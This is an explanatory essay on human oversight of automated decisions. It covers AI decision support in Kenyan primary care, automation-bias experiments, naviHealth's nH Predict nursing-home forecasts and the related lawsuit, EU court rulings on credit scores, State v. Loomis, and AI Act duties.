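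Long use of AI might also weaken the skills that doctors need to catch its errors. Before four Polish centres introduced AI software, experienced doctors there found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so differences between the patients in each period could explain the fall.

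### A safety net in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, software called AI Consult reviews clinicians' decisions, reversing the usual roles of doctor and computer. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the tool over 39,849 visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

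Whenever an officer finishes an important field in the patient's record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medication, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, along with local guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green means no concern, and yellow marks advice that the officer may open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge but need not follow.

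Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

Penda randomly gave half of its officers access to the tool and ran it unseen for the others. It tracked the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red at its last check. In the first weeks this was 35–40% in both groups, so many warnings changed nothing. Penda made the software faster, sent colleagues to coach the officers, and showed each officer how they compared with their peers. The share then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Officers with the tool also triggered fewer red warnings in the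 first place, which suggests that they had learned from earlier ones.

A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period of the study, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. Before the coaching began, the reduction in treatment errors was 4%, too small to distinguish from chance.

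The physicians judged what officers had written, so a fuller note could earn a better rating even if the patient received the same care. Pairs of physicians agreed only moderately on which records contained errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

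The physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of the visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, and in 33.6% of those that ended with a green check mark. The colours were therefore informative, but an officer who took green as approval would have been wrong about one treatment plan in three, by the physicians' standards.

### The randomised trial that followed

A later trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

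After adjustment for clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, the odds were higher with the tool, probably because the two groups drew their patients from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 585 patients to the control group and only 90 to the AI group. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and the researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays.

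Officers with the tool did record better diagnoses and treatment plans. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. Some patients may have benefited a great deal. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her find a sign of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect. The software could not listen to the child's heart, so Njeri had to find the sign with a stethoscope.

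In the trial's review of 1,000 red warnings, the officers' main failing was that they did not act fully on good advice, which is a different problem from the one in the mammogram experiment. Experts rated 92% of the warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's response to the advice unjustified in 716 cases. They had rated only 82 of the warnings as less than mostly appropriate, so at least 634 of those responses were to sound advice. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

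### Explanations

Dratsch proposed several safeguards after the mammogram experiment, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The safeguards included telling users how the system reasons and how confident it is.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help, and the other three saw GPT-4's answers in different formats.

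| What GPT-4 showed | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | How often they gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% for the first |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

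Step-by-step reasoning clearly gave the best overall result. Spitzer and colleagues say this is because it helped doctors spot GPT-4's errors, but the last column gives little support for that, since radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with the bare answer. Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. The format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, but the advantage was no longer significant on the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. The comparison of wrong answers also includes only four to seven cases per format.

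The poor result for the list of five is more surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses. In the sepsis experiment, too, physicians shown several options leaned towards the listed treatments, whether good or poor, and some complained about conflicting recommendations. A longer list takes more effort to check and may leave doctors less attention for the patient.

### Confidence ratings and withheld advice

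Confidence ratings could help doctors decide which advice to check most carefully. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the Pakistani trial, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a confidence score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points.

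The score physicians saw was the average of ratings from three language models from different families, not a rating from ChatGPT itself. This is closer to a second opinion than to a statement of confidence, and it probably worked better because the planted errors were not ones the models had made themselves. If all the models share a gap in their knowledge, they may give a natural error a high rating. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the ratings from that of the reminder about ChatGPT's general accuracy.

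A system can also abstain from giving advice when it is likely to be wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to this in an experiment on personal finance. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the system sometimes abstained, apparently because they had less of it to weigh against their own judgement. Other participants tended to accept less.

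The advice in that experiment was always sound, and the system abstained at random, so the results do not show whether abstention helps people catch errors. If doctors respond as the self-rated experts did, they would become more willing to accept the advice the system still gives, including its mistakes. The eye-tracking study suggests that a reader may also take a blank screen to mean that the scan is clear, so software that abstains should state that it has not assessed the case.

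### Forming a view first

Liu and colleagues recommend that trainee doctors state their own diagnosis and reasoning before they see the AI's. This should make it harder for a wrong suggestion to shape the doctor's first impression, but their article is a review and they did not test the recommendation.

AI Consult follows this order, since officers write down a decision before they see the model's comments. The Penda studies do not show how much the order matters, because they compared the tool with no tool rather than with the same advice given earlier. The order may also have a drawback. Officers in the studies often kept their own plans despite sound warnings, and a clinician who has already committed to a plan, or explained it to the patient, may be reluctant to change it.

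Writing a plan first also gives researchers the baseline that the mammogram experiment lacked. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues used this design in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026). At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics also examined each patient and assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests checked for common conditions. A hospital that kept both versions of every plan could count how often advice corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one.

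## A forecast of nursing-home stays that became a target

Doctors in the experiments with planted errors could reject a suggestion without risk to themselves. Case managers at naviHealth, an American company that manages care for health insurers, risked more by departing from their software's estimates. The software, nH Predict, estimated how long a patient would need to stay in a nursing home, and by 2022 the company was judging case managers partly on how closely stays matched the estimates.

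Medicare is the US public insurance for older people, and most of naviHealth's clients sell the private alternative, Medicare Advantage. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member, so they keep more of it when nursing-home stays are short. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after three days in hospital, and the private plans must cover the same basic care. UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Much of what is publicly known about naviHealth's methods comes from a series by Ross and Herman (2023) for the health news site STAT, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff.

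### What nH Predict was told

A case manager typed in the patient's main diagnosis and other medical problems, then used drop-down menus to answer questions such as whether the patient could eat with a spoon or read and understand a newspaper, and how much help they needed to reach the toilet. The software used these answers, along with the patient's age and living situation, to find similar people in a database of 6 million past patients. It then produced an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it took a few minutes to estimate a stay of 17 days.

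Staff ran the software in the hospital and again when the patient reached the nursing home, so the estimate could not reflect a later infection or fall. It could also contradict facts already on file. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told the Senate about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days beyond that. The published accounts do not establish whether nobody entered the prescription or the software gave it too little weight.

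The length of past stays is also a poor measure of how much care people needed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that it also depends on family support, access to the home and what patients can afford. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents such patients, told the Senate HELP Committee about a man named Jim, whose predicted stay was 14.2 to 17.8 days, though his doctors and therapists recommended 30 days of daily therapy. His insurer issued a denial on day 16 and stopped paying two days later. He went home on day 25 because he feared the bills, so a database would record a 25-day stay that reflects his finances more than his recovery.

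### Frances Walter's 17 days

In June 2019, 85-year-old Frances Walter was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth, and nH Predict estimated she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days.

NaviHealth's reviewers repeatedly cited this estimate when they assessed whether she still qualified for coverage. Two days before the denial, a medical director cited it again when asserting that she had recovered enough to lose coverage. The insurer stopped paying on day 17, after concluding that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone. Her medical notes from that month recorded pain at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

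Each mention of 16.6 days in the file repeated a single calculation, though the repetition may have made it look as if several professionals had reached the same view. The nursing home's notes were separate evidence against that forecast.

More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that Walter should be paid for over three weeks of care. She had used up her savings and gone onto Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, to keep recovering during the dispute. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a naviHealth document, apparently hers, with a 16.6-day estimate for a patient admitted on 3 June 2019.

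UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, and the staff targets that STAT uncovered date from later years, so an estimate could evidently sway a coverage decision without those targets.

### From estimate to target

Several former employees told STAT that the software helped them understand what patients were likely to need. Knowing the likely discharge date early can give a family time to arrange a ramp or a home nurse. Some nursing homes had also kept patients longer than necessary because Medicare paid for it, so an insurer had reason to look closely at long stays.

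The former employees said that after UnitedHealth bought the company, managers began to treat the predicted date as a deadline. Internal documents set case managers a goal of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022, and less than 1% in 2023. NaviHealth calculated the figure over a group of patients, so ten people with 100 predicted days between them could stay a total of 101 days.

In principle, a group target does not have to shorten anyone's care. Suppose nH Predict forecasts 17 days for each of ten patients, and they actually need 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 20, 26 and 32 days. The total is 170 days, as predicted. If everyone leaves when ready, the short stays offset the long ones and the case manager meets the target.

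Real groups rarely balance this evenly. One case manager told STAT about having 27 patients at a time. If needs varied as in the example and the forecast was right on average, more than 40% of case managers with 27 patients would miss a 1% goal by chance, and about a third would miss a 3% goal. The surest way to get back within the goal would be to shorten the longest stays, which are often those of the sickest patients. The 2023 goal also counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. If these stays lowered the total, a patient whose condition quickly worsened could help a case manager meet the goal.

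NaviHealth told STAT that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to the care of any individual patient. Chance would matter much less across all of the company's patients. But the goal appeared in a document on an individual case manager's performance, and a staff presentation tracked results month by month. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said her supervisors held her personally to the goal. She was fired in 2023 for missing her goals, including the one on length of stay, and for filing documents late.

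### How the target weakened the human check

Case managers assembled the records, ran the software and recommended either more care or a denial. A physician made the final decision. The documents that STAT describes set the length-of-stay goal for case managers, but do not establish that physicians had one too. The goal could still affect the files that physicians received. A case manager who thought a patient needed another week had to choose between saying so and meeting the goal. If they kept quiet, the physician got a file with no argument for a longer stay.

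Some case managers did ask for more time. They said physicians turned down most of their requests, and that their managers asked whether staff who kept making such requests needed retraining. When staff complained about one physician, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it was unaware of this complaint and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

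A training document told case managers how to respond when a nurse thought a patient could not safely leave the nursing home. They were to point out that the forecast was based on similar patients around the country, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The question is fair if the case manager is free to act on the answer. A nurse may know about a fall last night or a wound that has reopened, and nH Predict was unlikely to account for either.

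The person acting on a bad forecast can protect the patient only by departing from it when other evidence warrants that. NaviHealth's staff kept the formal power to do so, but the target discouraged them from using it. Even a case manager who did not trust the forecast at all had a reason to follow it, so this pressure did not depend on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

### Why the forecast can appear accurate

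Cutting off payment on the predicted day can make the forecast self-fulfilling. If payment for the same ten patients stops on day 17 and anyone still in the nursing home leaves that day, four patients leave on exactly the predicted day instead of one. The forecast's average error falls from 5.4 days to 2.7, even though the software hasn't improved and three patients have lost a total of 27 days of care.

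A sepsis alarm can look less accurate than it is because treatment prevents the sepsis it predicted. Cutting off coverage based on nH Predict's forecasts has the opposite effect, because it can end stays near the predicted date. An insurer that compared predicted with actual stays could therefore mistake the effect of its own cut-offs for proof that the software worked.

Retraining would make this worse. The ten recorded stays now average 14.3 days instead of 17. If developers add enough such records to the database, similar patients get a shorter estimate, and the insurer cuts off more of them:

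| Forecast | Predicted stay | Patients who leave too early | Average recorded stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.0 days | 3 of 10 | 14.3 days |
| Retrained once | 14.3 days | 5 of 10 | 13.2 days |
| Retrained twice | 13.2 days | 6 of 10 | 12.5 days |

Nobody outside the company knows whether this happened. A spokesperson told STAT that the database included other Medicare Advantage members, but declined to give details. Those members' insurers may well have cut some stays short. The effect would be weaker than in the table, because some patients win appeals or pay to stay longer.

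NaviHealth had published no study of the software's real-world performance when STAT investigated. A fair test would ask clinicians who had not seen the forecast to judge when each patient was safe to leave, and compare that day with the forecast. It would also count the patients who soon returned to hospital.

### The company's answer and the Senate's documents

UnitedHealth and naviHealth say that nH Predict is a guide for families and care providers, and that medical directors make every adverse coverage decision using Medicare's criteria. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a naviHealth spokesman says the predicted stays "are estimates only".

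A physician may well have approved every denial, but the claim that the software was only a guide is harder to accept. In Walter's case, a medical director cited the software's estimate to argue that she no longer met the criteria. A company also has little reason to ask its staff to match a number to within 1% if it regards that number as a rough guide.

The Senate inquiry's report, written by Democratic staff, adds less on this point than many accounts suggest. It found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests. These figures cover admissions, whereas the dispute over nH Predict is mainly about when stays end. The company was also changing other parts of its review process at the time. The subcommittee called the data troubling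 regardless of whether software or human discretion was responsible.

One document in the report, a presentation from January 2022, described a care coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that if this meant nH Predict decided on admissions, the document was wrong. But one current and one former employee told STAT that naviHealth had used the software to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023. Responding to the report as a whole, the company said it mischaracterised its clinical practices, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*.

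### What successful appeals can show

Critics often point to how many denials insurers reverse on appeal. The most reliable figures come from the US health department's inspector general, in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of these denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed.

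Out of 1,000 refusals, patients appealed 180 and won 171. Nobody tested the other 820, so the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17%, if all 820 were correct, to 99%, if none were. The true share is probably well inside that range, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but it can't be calculated from the reversal rate. To estimate it, somebody would have to review a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

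An appeal may succeed because it brings new records, even if the first reviewer judged the original evidence correctly. An insurer may also reverse a denial for tactical reasons. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of approving late-stage appeals so that nobody completes the process.

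The figures are poor evidence about nH Predict in particular. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals on appeal, barely more than the 95% for the whole group. The figures also concern admissions in 2024, and according to the employees, naviHealth had stopped using the software to screen admissions by then. But the figures do suggest that first reviews across the industry were often bad.

The "90% error rate" that circulates online is even weaker evidence. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* traces it to the complaint in the same lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. By those figures, the 90% rate is based on only about two of every thousand denials.

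Winning an appeal does not always secure the care, either. A former case manager told STAT that a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could begin another review. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost a third a few days later. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth said it may issue repeated denials because an obstacle to discharge is gone, or because it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

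### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, on behalf of everyone in the same position.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law displaced most of the plaintiffs' claims. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). UnitedHealthcare had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court may therefore have to decide how much a physician must do before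 a decision counts as the physician's own. European judges have faced a similar question about credit scores.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to supplant physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose how, since November 2017, it has evaluated and paid the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations on this care. These records could show whether physicians also had targets. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data, so the plaintiffs may learn more about how staff used the forecast than about how good it was. The order does not resolve whether nH Predict decided coverage.

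The plaintiffs have since argued that members paid too much for plans that promised a review by clinicians (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator.

The court had not certified the case as a class action when HEALTH CARE un-covered wrote its account, after the summer of 2026. The plaintiffs' expert evidence on certification was due in September. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2025) scheduled work with trial experts until April 2027, and the court has since moved some deadlines, so a trial is unlikely before mid-2027.

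### Rules on coverage algorithms

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity on each patient's circumstances and barred them from relying on software that leaves those circumstances out. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay but may not end payment on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

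That would rule out stopping payment just because day 17 had arrived. It offers less protection when a clinician reassesses the patient while a manager watches how far the stay has run past the forecast. To address this gap, the Senate subcommittee recommended that the agency extend its rules to keep predictive software from unduly influencing human reviewers.

Some states have also passed laws. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only licensed clinicians to decide medical necessity and bars coverage software from relying solely on group data. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires a medical director to use independent judgement before an insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary. Neither law is likely to help most patients in Walter's position, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

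Lipschutz (2026), of the non-profit Center for Medicare Advocacy, testified in January 2026 in favour of the Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act, which was then still a bill in Congress. Meanwhile, the federal government has begun testing AI tools in traditional Medicare, which rarely requires approval before treatment. The test uses them to review requests for a limited set of services, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

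## The SCHUFA ruling and European duties on those who use a score

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely a person is to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and sells the score to banks and other businesses. When a woman asked about the score behind a refused loan, SCHUFA told her that those businesses made the actual decisions, much as UnitedHealth says that physicians, not nH Predict, decide when it stops paying for a patient's care. In December 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing the score can itself be a decision, with legal duties for the agency.

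### A refused loan and a secret formula

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, concerns a woman it refers to as OQ. A lender turned her down after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but treated the factors it used and their weights as trade secrets.

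OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined to act. OQ then took the matter to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court how to interpret the law. The lender was not a party to the case and probably could not have explained the score, because a bank generally does not have the details of an agency's calculation.

### When a score is already a decision

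Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The court reads Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects.

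This was the court's first chance to interpret the article, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars. The court found that all three conditions for the prohibition were met:

- "Decision" is a broad term that can include the calculation of a probability.
- The processing was solely automated, because SCHUFA's scoring was a form of automated profiling.
- The score affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

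An agency that produces a score therefore makes an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on that score to agree, carry out or end a contract, so the court did not have to examine what the bank's staff had done. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, a loan officer's click on "confirm" might have been enough for the bank to argue that a human had decided.

The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If SCHUFA's score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, OQ could not use the GDPR to demand that SCHUFA explain the automated decision. She might have that right against the bank, but the bank would have little to tell her. The ruling puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which knows how it calculated the score.

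### What an agency knows about its clients

This test is difficult because it makes the agency's legal position depend on what the client does afterwards. Suppose two banks request a score for the same applicant. One bank's software rejects everyone below a cut-off, while an officer at the other also reads the applicant's payslips and treats the score as one piece of evidence. SCHUFA does the same calculation for both, but only the first bank clearly draws strongly on the result.

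Even refusal rates would not show how much each bank relies on the score. Suppose both banks refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Without the score, the first bank would have refused 40 of them and the second 90, because the second bank's officers find most of the same problems in the payslips. The score changes the outcome for 55 applicants at the first bank and 5 at the second. But those 5 are half of the 10 applicants whom the second bank's officers would otherwise have accepted, so the score still has a large effect when the officers would have disagreed with it. The ruling does not specify which of these figures matters. The finding it relied on, that a low score almost always leads to a refusal, is true of both banks.

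A bank could measure the difference by having officers decide a sample of applications before they see the score, but the agency cannot. German banks report many loans to SCHUFA, so it may learn that a low-scoring applicant got a loan. If no new loan appears, though, the applicant may have changed their mind rather than been refused. The agency could require clients by contract not to rely on the score alone, but as with Palantir's contracts for Maven, such a clause would not show what the client's staff do.

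This is a good argument against punishing an agency for client practices it cannot see, but a weaker one against making it explain its score, because SCHUFA can describe its own calculation without any information about the bank. An agency's simplest option is to assume that every client relies strongly on its scores. It would then need one of Article 22's exceptions to cover all its scoring.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

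The next major case dealt with what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It said it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her.

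An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the company had done enough, although the company had provided nothing more. CK went back to court, and the Court of Justice of the European Union gave its answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the first ruling.

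The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form CK can understand. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

Suppose a score starts at 500, rises by 20 for each year in the current job and falls by 150 for each unpaid bill on file, and a phone operator requires 520 for a contract. An applicant with four years in her job and one unpaid bill scores 430. She would learn from a useful explanation that without the bill she would have scored 580 and got the contract. She could then reply that she paid the bill or that it belongs to somebody with the same name, and she may be the best person to check such entries.

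This kind of explanation is easy to understand but hard to verify. CK had already received one account of her credit standing that did not match the decision. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving her a list of scores calculated under the same rule over 12 months, so that she could check the company's account against them. The EU court did not require such a list. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

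### Germany's new scoring law

The SCHUFA ruling created a problem for Germany because existing German law regulated the use of scores but not their production. The Wiesbaden court therefore seriously doubted that this law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. Parliament replaced the law with a new § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. The text is in the Bundestag committee report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026).

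The new law permits scores for decisions about contracts, but restricts the data used to calculate them. Companies may not base scores on a person's name, age, sex, address, social media data or bank account transactions, or on sensitive data such as health or religion. Under the old law, they could use addresses as long as these were not the only data. A credit agency may count an unpaid debt only under certain conditions, for example if a court has confirmed it, or if the creditor has sent at least two written reminders and a warning and the debtor has not disputed it. These conditions give the person a chance to object before the debt affects their score, but do not prove that the debt is real.

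On request, anyone who produces a score must disclose the data and criteria used, the weights of the most influential criteria, how meaningful the score is, and who received it. A person can also contest a decision based on a score and have a human decide.

These duties apply to scores made or used for contract decisions, no matter how much the client relies on them. This avoids having to measure reliance, but it may exceed Germany's powers. The EU court held that member states may not add their own conditions to several of the GDPR's general grounds for processing data. Germany can regulate automated decisions through the exception in Article 22, but if a bank barely considers a score, the score may not count as an automated decision.

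Bitkom (2026), a German technology industry association, objected to a draft of § 37a, arguing that the SCHUFA case concerned only scores from outside agencies. It also argued that the absolute ban on address and account data would endanger established fraud prevention methods and harm consumers. The objection about account data has some merit, because a steady salary may be the best evidence in favour of someone who has never borrowed.

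Others worry that the law gives people too little protection. In *§ 37a Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*, a motion in the Bavarian parliament, Guttenberger, Flierl and colleagues (2026) called for an early evaluation of whether agencies should have to inform people without being asked, and whether people can get false entries corrected in practice. According to the motion, a court in Lübeck has asked the EU court whether companies may send customer data to agencies in bulk without consent. If they may not, agencies could lose much of the data they rely on.

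### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new Article 22 would state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender could then rely on the contract exception more easily, even if it has staff who could assess applications.

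EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Governments seem to have had doubts too, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*), so the final wording is still open.

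### A risk score in a Wisconsin courtroom

An American court took a different approach seven years before the SCHUFA ruling. In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

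Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. The report must also warn the judge that:

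- the company does not disclose how it calculates the scores
- the scores rest on data about groups and cannot identify particular high-risk individuals
- nobody had validated the software on Wisconsin's population
- some studies suggest that it may rate minority offenders as riskier than it should
- its developers did not design it for sentencing

The court gave weight to Loomis's ability to check the input, which came from public records and his own answers. He could correct a wrong conviction date, but he could not find out how much that date had affected his score. In Europe, separate rules cover criminal justice. Under the GDPR rulings on credit scores, however, trade secrecy does not automatically defeat a request for an explanation of how much a piece of data affected a score.

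The Wisconsin rule also depends on the judge's account of how much the score mattered. The sentencing judge said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but people are poor at judging what influenced them, and he had not written down a sentence before he read the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely on" it. That distinction is as hard for an outsider to apply as the SCHUFA ruling's phrase "draws strongly".

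It is also unclear whether warnings make much difference. The doctors in Pakistan who had trained to evaluate a language model's output still did worse when its advice contained errors. Judges may be more careful, but the Wisconsin warning is the same in every case, so it cannot alert them to a mistake in a particular defendant's file.

### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. These duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. An amendment in July 2026 moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same new date.

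Article 14 mainly concerns the makers, who must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The Act also names automation bias, and overseers must be able to remain aware of it, particularly when the system gives recommendations for a human decision. The article requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data.

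Article 26 applies to deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor how the system operates, report certain risks and incidents, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. To the extent that they control the input data, they must also ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

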